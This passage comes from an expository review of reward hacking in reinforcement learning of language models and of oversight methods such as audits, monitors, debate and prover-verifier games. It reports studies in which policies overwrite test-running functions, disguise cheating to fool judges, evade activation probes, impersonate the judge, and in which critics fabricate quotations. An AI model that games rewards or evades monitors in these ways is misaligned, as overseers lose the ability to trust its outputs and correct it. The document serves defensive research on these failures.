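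For the date function, a program could generate pairs of date ranges at random. If every range within March is equally likely, about 4.4% of pairs would expose the `<` mistake. Ten pairs would catch it 36% of the time and a hundred pairs 99% of the time. The program would need the right answers, which it could get from a slow but simple method that repeatedly merges any two ranges that share a day. But the small random inputs in the competition example missed the slow loop, so random checks can't replace a search for particular weaknesses.

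### Changing the grading criteria during training

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested a form of variation under sustained training. Their judge, which has no tools, grades answers to medical and science questions against a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. The reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets.

At each training step, the researchers left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria. They scored every answer to a question on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares those answers with each other. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another developer scored the policy's answers to separate questions.

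Without dropout, the 8B model's score on the science questions peaked at 67.5% and had fallen by 21.5 points at step 600. With dropout, which left out half the criteria, it peaked at 69.8% and fell by 16.4 points. On the medical questions, the average score late in training was 30.1% with dropout and 28.2% without it. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Each result comes from a single run.

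One reason for the modest effect is that dropout doesn't add any checks. Let $f$ be the share of criteria left out, $w_k$ the weight of criterion $k$, and $\delta_k$ the amount by which an answer exceeds its group's average on that criterion. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the answer's advantage has the following mean and variance, up to a constant scale:

$$\text{mean} = (1 - f)\sum_k w_k \delta_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1 - f)\sum_k w_k^2 \delta_k^2$$

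The mean points in the same direction as with the full rubric. Dropout only adds noise, and it adds the most to answers whose lead depends on one criterion. With $f = 0.5$ and equal weights of 1, a lead of 1 on a single criterion has a variance of 0.25, while a lead of 0.1 on each of ten criteria has a total variance of 0.025. Yang and colleagues think this noise makes it harder for the policy to learn a trick that satisfies one criterion, but they don't regard the explanation as established.

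Choosing checks at random could be more useful to a tool-using judge that can't check everything. In the report with 20 figures, random checks would eventually reach errors that a fixed set of checks would always miss. No one seems to have tested this in training.

Duplicate checks weaken the randomness. If two criteria require the same thing and each independently has a 50% chance of being left out, both are absent only 25% of the time. Leaving out similar criteria together further improved the stronger judge's scores at every model size.

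They also tried POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ. On the medical questions it did worse than ordinary training, with an average late score of 27.0%. The researchers suspect that it put more weight on criteria that the policy was learning to exploit. Answers can differ on a criterion just because some of them use a trick and others don't, and that doesn't make the criterion a discriminating check.

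Medical scores peaked at 31.5% with dropout and 31.2% without it, so a developer who used the stronger judge to decide when to stop training would have gained little from dropout on these questions.

### Training the tester and the coder together

Another way to vary the checks is to train a tester alongside the policy, so that the tests become harder as the policy's programs improve. But if a test earns a reward whenever correct programs pass it, the tester can learn to write tests that nearly every program passes, as *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns. Nunez and Najafirad call this "permissiveness collapse".

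They propose rewarding a test for its mutual information with correctness, which measures how much the test's result reduces uncertainty about whether a program is correct. The earlier group of eight date functions had four correct versions, two with the `<` mistake and two that crash. The table shows how this reward would score four possible tests if each program is simply right or wrong.

| Test | Versions that pass | Mutual information | Rewarded? |
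|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | all eight | 0 bits | no |
| Heavily overlapping ranges should merge | four correct, two with `<` | 0.31 bits | yes |
| Touching ranges should merge | four correct | 1 bit | yes |
| Touching ranges should stay separate | two with `<` | 0.31 bits | no |

The last test is the one the judge copied from the faulty code earlier. Any program that passes it is certain to be wrong, so it is as informative as the test with overlapping ranges, but in the wrong direction. The method therefore gives no reward to tests that wrong programs are more likely to pass than correct ones. This requires ground-truth data on which programs are correct.

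In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a coder and a tester as separate models for 111 steps. The coder earned more for passing tests, and the tester earned more when its tests were valid and when the coder's programs failed them. The researchers kept the models separate because a single model that writes both programs and tests can earn easy rewards by writing weak tests for itself. They ran each new test on a reference solution, which supplied the right answer if the tester's was wrong.

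When the smallest tester was rewarded only for valid tests, it learned to write trivial ones, which inflated the coder's rewards. When it was rewarded only for making programs fail, training became unstable. An equal mix of the two rewards worked best. With that mix, the smallest coder averaged 56.95% on three benchmarks, compared with 56.23% after training on human-written tests. For the largest coder, the figures were 70.72% and 70.37%.

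The testers improved mainly in the accuracy of their expected answers. With five tests, they caught slightly fewer planted faults at all three model sizes than testers from a single-model method that Wang and colleagues used for comparison. The opposing rewards helped the coder a little but didn't clearly make the tester better at finding faults.

Seeing the program helped the tester. When the researchers hid it, the smallest coder's score on one benchmark fell from 72.69% to 68.66%. Hiding the code helped in the earlier experiments on test writing, but those had no reference solution to correct the answers that models copied from the code.

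Other joint methods run into different shortcuts. *V1* (2026) describes a verifier that learns to give every solution a safe, middling score, and a generator that may start to produce empty solutions because the verifier can easily recognize them as wrong. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) trains the tester first to write valid tests and then to find counterexamples. It scores the coder only on tests from the dataset, so a weak tester can't inflate the coder's reward.

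All of these methods depend on reference tests or solutions. Without them, if a coder and a tester both wrongly treated touching ranges as separate, the tester's checks would never expose the mistake. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) recommends freezing the tester after training and evaluating it on new tasks and on errors from other model families. This would reveal whether the tester had learned only the weaknesses of the coder it trained with.

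### Fuzzing the verifier before training

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) fuzzed verifiers for maths answers, tool calls and code, searching automatically for wrong answers that they accepted. Ray tested a deliberately buggy version and a stricter version of each verifier on the same altered answers. The buggy versions accepted 83% of wrong maths answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs, while the stricter versions accepted none.

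Adding checks one at a time showed which fixes reduced the buggy maths verifier's false-positive rate. The verifier originally accepted any response whose first number was right. Requiring a marker for the final answer as well lowered the rate from 83% to 23%. A check for contradictory answers made no further difference, and a tighter numerical comparison then reduced the rate to zero.

A verifier can have a low false-positive rate because it fails to parse answers. The jsonschema tool accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it also parsed none of them. In another test, a stricter maths verifier removed the false positives of an existing one, but the share of responses parsed fell from 90% to 76%. Fuzzing should therefore include correct answers in unusual formats.

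Ray used simple optimizers that chose among fixed answer templates, rather than training a language model. The optimizers easily exploited the buggy verifiers, so the flaws were easy to find, but this does not show how a real policy would behave. A developer could fuzz a tool-using judge by planting errors in correct outputs and running the judge on each one several times, as in the audit suggested earlier.

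*SimHack* (2026) predicts when reward hacking will begin, using a simulator built from 325 training runs on coding problems. Its median error was 11.3% of the actual onset time. The onset depended on the training setup as well as on how often the starting policy cheated. For example, hacking began earlier when the policy made more attempts per problem. A developer could use such a prediction to decide when to start looking closely at a run.

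### Penalties from monitors

The Qwen Team's monitor, which reduced the reward for cheating, worked well against a list of known tricks. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested less specific monitors in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems for 400 steps, with ten runs per setup. The policy could cheat by overwriting the function that ran the tests.

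One monitor was a language-model judge and the other a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's activations. With either monitor, most runs still ended in cheating. In runs with the judge, the policy more often made its cheating look legitimate. In those runs, 29% of cheating responses had an explanation after the code, compared with 5% in runs without a monitor. The policy also learned to evade the probe, at first by exploiting the probe's existing errors and later by changing its own activations.

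The researchers compared these monitors with simulated ones that had access to the right answer but sometimes gave the wrong one at random. The simulated monitors, at 70% or 90% accuracy, suppressed cheating at least as well as the realistic monitors, even when the realistic ones had been more accurate before training. At 90% accuracy, cheating earned an average reward of about 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25. Because the errors were random, the policy had no pattern to exploit. This agrees with the earlier experiments, in which random verifier errors did less harm than consistent ones.

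Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but were more likely to teach evasion. Including easier problems reduced cheating, presumably because honest attempts succeeded more often. But in *SimHack*, moving from easy to hard problems made cheating worse.

### Spending a limited number of audits

A monitor cannot flag honest mistakes, so catching them requires a better check of the output. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that observations from ordinary training are generally not enough to detect the errors a verifier accepts. They propose auditing some outputs to get separate evidence of correctness. In their experiments, which included a language model, corrections based on partial audits reduced accepted errors and made correct responses more common.

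*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) examines how to use a limited number of audits with GRPO. Suppose six of eight programs pass a weak test, and an audit finds that all six are wrong. If their reward drops from 1 to 0, all eight programs have the same reward, so every advantage is zero. If it drops to −1 instead, the six wrong programs get an advantage of −0.58, compared with +0.58 without the audit. In general, if a pass earns $a$ and a failure earns $b$, the reward for a wrong program that passed should be $2b - a$.

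The choice of outputs to audit mattered too. In runs on coding problems, cheating rates under random audits were 36–56% late in training. A method that chose audits according to how GRPO uses the rewards brought cheating close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs, with about half as many audits as checking individual passes at random. Random selection can therefore waste audits when a developer can tell where they will have the most effect.

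### Verifiers that the policy never trained on

A held-out verifier scores the policy without contributing to its reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training verifier's verdicts with those of three frontier judges from different developers, and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. A growing gap between the two scores suggests that the policy is learning to satisfy the training verifier in particular. But both scores use the same rubric, so the gap can't reveal a flaw in it.

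*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring the final answers with two judges that don't see the rubric. Both judges scored the models trained with the rubric higher than their baselines, but only by about one point out of 100. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which a strong training judge showed no increase in wrongly credited criteria, yet judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78% of prompts.

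A judge from a different developer may still share the training judge's weaknesses. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) cites evidence that answers that fool one judge also fool judges from other model families. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that, after training against reasoning judges, also fooled the stronger judge meant to measure the true quality of their outputs.

A held-out verifier is therefore more useful if it relies on different evidence as well as a different model. For the date function, it could compare the program's output with that of the slow merging method on random ranges. For factual claims, people could use the neutral questions suggested earlier. Such checks may be too expensive to run on every output, but a developer could run them on a sample every few dozen steps. Their scores should not be part of the reward. Even then, the scores will become less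 informative if the developer keeps adjusting the training setup to improve them.

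## What this means for supervising models stronger than their judges

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot reliably evaluate unaided. One approach gives a weaker judge tools and trains a stronger policy on its verdicts. Confirmatory checks will probably do more harm here than in the experiments described so far.

A judge can choose a discriminating check only for a mistake it thinks of, and a policy more capable than its judge can make mistakes the judge would never think of. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier evidence that larger models write outputs that are harder to criticize, although they are also better critics.

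The developer is also less likely to notice the problem because, unlike in the training experiments, no program or reference answer supplies the true reward. On hard tasks, training also has few correct outputs to reinforce, as in the three-type example.

### How strongly each use selects

The damage from a blind spot depends on what the developer does with the verdicts.

| Use of the judge | What the verdicts change | Effect of a persistent blind spot |
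|---|---|---|
| One-off evaluation | nothing in the model | the score is too high |
| Choice among n samples | which output the user receives | some chosen outputs are wrong, but only in ways the model already produces |
| Training reward | what the policy writes | wrong outputs of that kind can become common |
| Audit of a finished model | whether the developer releases it | a harmful model can pass if its training favoured the same blind spot |

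In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment measured the effect of using a weaker judge to choose among a model's solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 questions, and the judge gave each one a probability of being correct. The judge had to answer in a single token, so it could not reason or run a test first. The researchers then calculated what happens when a developer picks the highest-scoring of up to 20 solutions. On visual puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points. On programming questions, the chosen solutions scored higher but were less often correct.

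Reinforcement learning can go further, because the policy can learn tricks too rare to appear in a sample. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that had no reference answer. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept rising. The policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them.

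The judge's parameters never changed, but its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. So a policy can learn to write outputs that make a judge check less. If a tool-using judge responded the same way, it might make fewer tool calls as training went on, though no one seems to have measured this.

An audit applies no selection pressure the first time, but a developer who audits 20 versions of a model and releases the highest-scoring one has applied best-of-20 selection on the audit score.

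### Using the same judge for reward and audit

Developers often test a trained model on new problems to check that it has learned more than the answers to the old ones, but this doesn't help if the same judge scores the new answers. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the reward also rose on problems that the policy had not seen in training, even as accuracy on those problems fell. The gap between the rewards on old and new problems was smaller with the judge than with exact answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that mathematical skills are fairly specific to the question, whereas a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, so a trick that fools the judge carries over easily.

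A different judge may share the training judge's weaknesses, and training makes any overlap matter more. Suppose that the untrained policy writes 100 wrong outputs, and that the training judge and a second judge each accept 20 of them. If their errors were unrelated, they would both accept only about four of the same outputs. If they had similar habits, they might share 15. (These numbers are illustrations.)

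After long training, almost all the remaining wrong outputs will be of kinds the training judge accepts. If the mix of those kinds stays the same, a second judge with similar habits will accept 15 out of every 20, so its false-positive rate will rise from 20% to 75%. If the second judge's errors were unrelated to the training judge's, the rate would stay at 20%. If the training judge is also the auditor, the rate will be close to 100%. An accuracy test on the untrained policy's outputs would not distinguish these cases, because both judges start with the same error rate.

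*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested panels of three to seven judges on scientific claims. None of the tested ways of combining language-model judges significantly improved their accuracy, even with more judges. When similar judges deliberated, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority accepted the right one. This pattern reversed in diverse panels.

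### Letting another model choose the checks

If a judge doesn't know which check would expose an error, another model might tell it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a training method. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, a weaker judge picks the winner, and a model earns reward by winning. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. A consultant arguing for a wrong answer has an incentive to point the judge to evidence that fits that answer.

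Debate is appealing because a refutation can be much easier to check than to find. In the date example, a critic only has to tell the judge to try 1–5 and 5–9 March. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Irving and colleagues proved that a judge limited to polynomial time can answer any question in PSPACE if both debaters play optimally. PSPACE is the set of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and computer scientists believe many of them are far too hard for such a judge alone. Real debaters don't play optimally, so the proof is weak evidence about how a trained language model would behave.

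Debate experiments in 2024 had mixed results. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped weaker judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tested maths, coding and logic problems where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. On these problems, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly. Elasky and colleagues think some of the earlier gains came from retrieving evidence rather than checking it better. A judge with search tools can already retrieve evidence, so the results from problems where the judge saw everything are probably the better guide to what debate would add.

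Another approach, the prover–verifier game, trains a stronger model to write solutions that a weaker one can check. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained such a prover in repeated rounds against a small verifier to make its solutions easier to evaluate. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), one model solves the problem and a second one, the translator, writes the proof. The translator must write a convincing proof of the solver's answer half the time and of a wrong answer the other half, and the verifier learns to tell the two apart.

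In the paper's game, the verifier commits to a strategy and the translator responds. According to a theorem in the paper, at equilibrium the faithful translator preserves the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts proofs of correct answers and rejects proofs of wrong ones. Real training may not reach that equilibrium. The method also uses correct answers to train the verifier, so in scalable oversight a developer would have to train it on easier problems and hope it still worked on harder ones.

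### What the critic and the judge each have to do

For a critic to help, it has to find real flaws and the judge has to act on them. Suppose a judge alone accepts 95% of correct outputs and 60% of wrong ones, as in the earlier Bayes example, and a critic can only turn an acceptance into a rejection. Let $c$ be the chance that the critic finds a real flaw in a wrong output that the judge would have accepted, and $w$ the chance that the judge acts on it. Let $f$ be the chance that the critic raises a false objection to a correct output, and $v$ the chance that the judge believes it. The acceptance rates are then

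$$\text{correct: } 0.95(1 - fv), \qquad \text{wrong: } 0.60(1 - cw)$$

A pass becomes stronger evidence only if $cw > fv$. Suppose the critic finds half of the flaws and the judge acts on 80% of those. The judge then accepts 36% of wrong outputs instead of 60%. But if the critic also objects to every correct output, and the judge acts on 40% of those objections, the judge accepts only 57% of correct outputs. With half of all outputs correct, a passing output still has a 0.61 probability of being correct, the same as without the critic. If the judge could test objections and acted on only 5% of the false ones, the probability would rise to about 0.71.

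In Elasky and colleagues' experiments on debate, a stronger model proposed solutions to programming problems or visual puzzles, another copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge gave the verdict. Debate beat consultancy for three of five pairs of models. In those three, debate lowered the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many correct ones as under consultancy. Adding a second consultant did not close the gap on the programming problems, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain there.

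In the two pairs where debate made no difference, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. The judges also largely stopped checking. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, the GPT-OSS judge had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% with consultancy, depending on the format, but in only 16–31% once a critic had given its opinion. The judge summarized the critic's view instead of testing it, much as some tool-using judges deferred to an expert's note. With only five pairs, the experiment can't separate the effect of a better critic from that of a more capable judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later account that adds maths problems, reports that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of capability.

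People can also give arguments the wrong weight. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 participants read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. Rewriting one side's arguments with jargon, fallacies, extra length or repeated early claims shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one language model, so ordinary arguments would probably have less effect.

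In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, but consultancy did not improve it. Results for weaker language-model judges were mixed. When the judges had no planted prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

### Giving the critic a reason to look

A critic that can find a flaw may still have no reason to search for it. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models that could either call a program correct or submit an input that breaks it. Calling it correct earned a fixed reward $b$, with no check. A working counterexample earned $r$, and a failed one earned nothing. If the model's counterexamples work with probability $p$, then on a faulty program it does better to look for one when

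$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

One coding model started with a $p$ of 0.735, so the reward for a counterexample had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for calling the program correct. In experiments on logic, code and maths, no run that started above the threshold ended with the model almost always taking the unchecked option. Some runs that started just below it also recovered, because training improved the model's counterexamples. When the researchers instead rewarded counterexamples at random, with the same average reward at the start, every run below the threshold ended with the model almost always taking the unchecked option.

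Setting the reward for counterexamples too high caused the opposite problem. At $pr/b = 3$, two coding models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct. The right reward also depends on how hard the flaws are to find. If a stronger policy's mistakes were so subtle that only one counterexample in 20 worked, the reward for a counterexample would have to be more than 20 times the reward for calling the program correct.

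In a standard debate, the critic earns reward whenever the judge rejects the output, so training encourages it to object whether or not the objection is correct. Kenton and colleagues saw this in their runs with a critic, which they told to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded and had learned to raise trivial ambiguities in the problem's wording as well as real gaps in the reasoning.

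### Training with a critic

According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), debate should get better as models do, provided that their skill at refuting arguments grows along with their skill at making them. Kenton and colleagues' debate runs test this condition under sustained training. One policy learned both to solve the maths problems and to criticize the solutions. The frozen judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

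| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Exact answers | 77.3% |

The difference in peak accuracy is small, and the published confidence in it is too high because the researchers treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak afterwards, and the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer. This stability matters more than the difference in peaks because a developer without exact answers couldn't know when to stop training.

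Some of debate's advantage may come from slower training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training is unlikely to explain all of it, because the debate runs also reached a higher peak. A weakened judge also held up better when the solver could reply to the critic than when it couldn't.

The critic itself exploited the judge. Without a limit on length, it won nearly every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge tended to favour. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Against the weakened judge, which could not reason before answering, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They also found that a model could learn to recognize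 wrong solutions fairly well but learned only slowly to convince the judge of the right verdict.

Critics that did not learn alongside the solver performed no better than the judge alone, or worse. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, by contrast, a critic usually restored the accuracy lost to choosing solutions by the judge's score, and optimizing the critic as well made no clear difference. The amount of selection could explain the disagreement. A fixed critic may be enough when choosing among 20 solutions, but a policy that trains against it for many steps can learn what the critic misses.

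The judge appears to have had no tools in any of these experiments, and Kenton and colleagues told the critic in their prompts that it could not run code or search. A judge with a sandbox could run the input that a critic proposes, and would be less likely to believe a false objection. Training could also reward only the objections that hold up when tested, as it did when Arbiter learned to find counterexamples. The judge would still need to know the right output for that input, and for a subtle task it might not.

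### Can a fixed judge be good enough?

Some researchers think an imperfect judge is good enough if it ranks better outputs above worse ones and the developer has audited it. Arunkumar and colleagues found that they could predict the kind of failure each verifier would cause from such an audit and a short pilot run that measured how often every output got the same score. Their language-model judge, which caused no harm, and the evidence that training tolerates random errors also support this view. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes post-training in general as robust to erroneous rewards.

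The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* is less optimistic. It concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective" as a policy becomes more capable, so verifiers have to develop along with it. The team bases this on having replaced judges that its policies had learned to exploit. Those cases show that several plausible judges failed, but not that every fixed verifier must. A proof assistant such as Lean checks formal proofs soundly and deterministically, as Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Research Agents*. A stronger prover doesn't make it less reliable, although people can still state the wrong theorem.

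Much of the evidence for the two positions is compatible, because an audit tests a judge on particular outputs, whereas the Qwen Team's claim is about what happens when training changes those outputs. A judge can rank a small model's explanations well for 150 steps and still fail against a stronger model that has trained for longer. Anyone who relies on audits should therefore repeat them as the policy changes.

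The remaining disagreement is whether the judge has to change. The judge never changed in Kenton and colleagues' runs, and it stayed informative for longer because a critic that was learning chose what to point out to it. That supports the Qwen Team's view that some part of the verification has to adapt, but suggests that this part could be the choice of checks rather than the judge.

### What a developer could report

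Readers of published work often can't check how a system reached its results. Ding and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. They propose a checklist that links each disclosure to a failure it could reveal. Reporting three measurements could similarly reveal failures in a tool-using judge used in training. These measurements are inferences from the experiments on judges and training, and no one seems to have proposed them together as a standard.

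To measure the share of a judge's checks that could have refuted an output, the developer would keep a set of wrong outputs with known errors and rerun the judge's logged checks on them. If a judge ran 20 tests on the date function and a version with the `<` mistake would fail two of them, the share for that mistake would be 10%. One check that catches the error is enough to reject an output, so the developer should also report how many outputs received at least one. For factual claims, the developer could plant a false date, rerun the judge's method of writing queries and see whether the results contradict the date. Like the audits described earlier, these figures cover only errors that someone thought to include.

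A judge's false-positive rate can be far higher on outputs optimized against it than on the untrained policy's mistakes. To measure the higher rate, experts would label a sample of the trained policy's outputs, including ones the judge rejected, and calculate the share of wrong outputs it accepted for each kind of mistake. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if the judge accepts none of 300 wrong outputs, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 1%. Before training, a developer could get an early warning by generating many outputs and labelling the ones the judge scores highest.

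**Agreement with held-out checks during training.** Kenton and colleagues tracked this with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{C_A W_R - C_R W_A}{\sqrt{C \, W \, A \, R}}$$

where $C$ and $W$ are the numbers of correct and wrong outputs, and $A$ and $R$ are the numbers of outputs that the judge accepts and rejects. $C_A$ is the number of correct outputs that it accepts, $W_R$ the number of wrong outputs that it rejects, and so on. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means that the verdicts carry no information. Their results suggest that how fast the value falls may matter more than where it starts.

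A fall in the coefficient does not by itself show that the policy has become worse. In the three-type example with equal acceptance rates, the coefficient drops from 0.74 to 0 on the easier task and from 0.22 to 0 on the harder one, but the policy ends up 86% correct in one case and 17% correct in the other. The developer would therefore need to report the policy's accuracy on the held-out checks alongside the coefficient.
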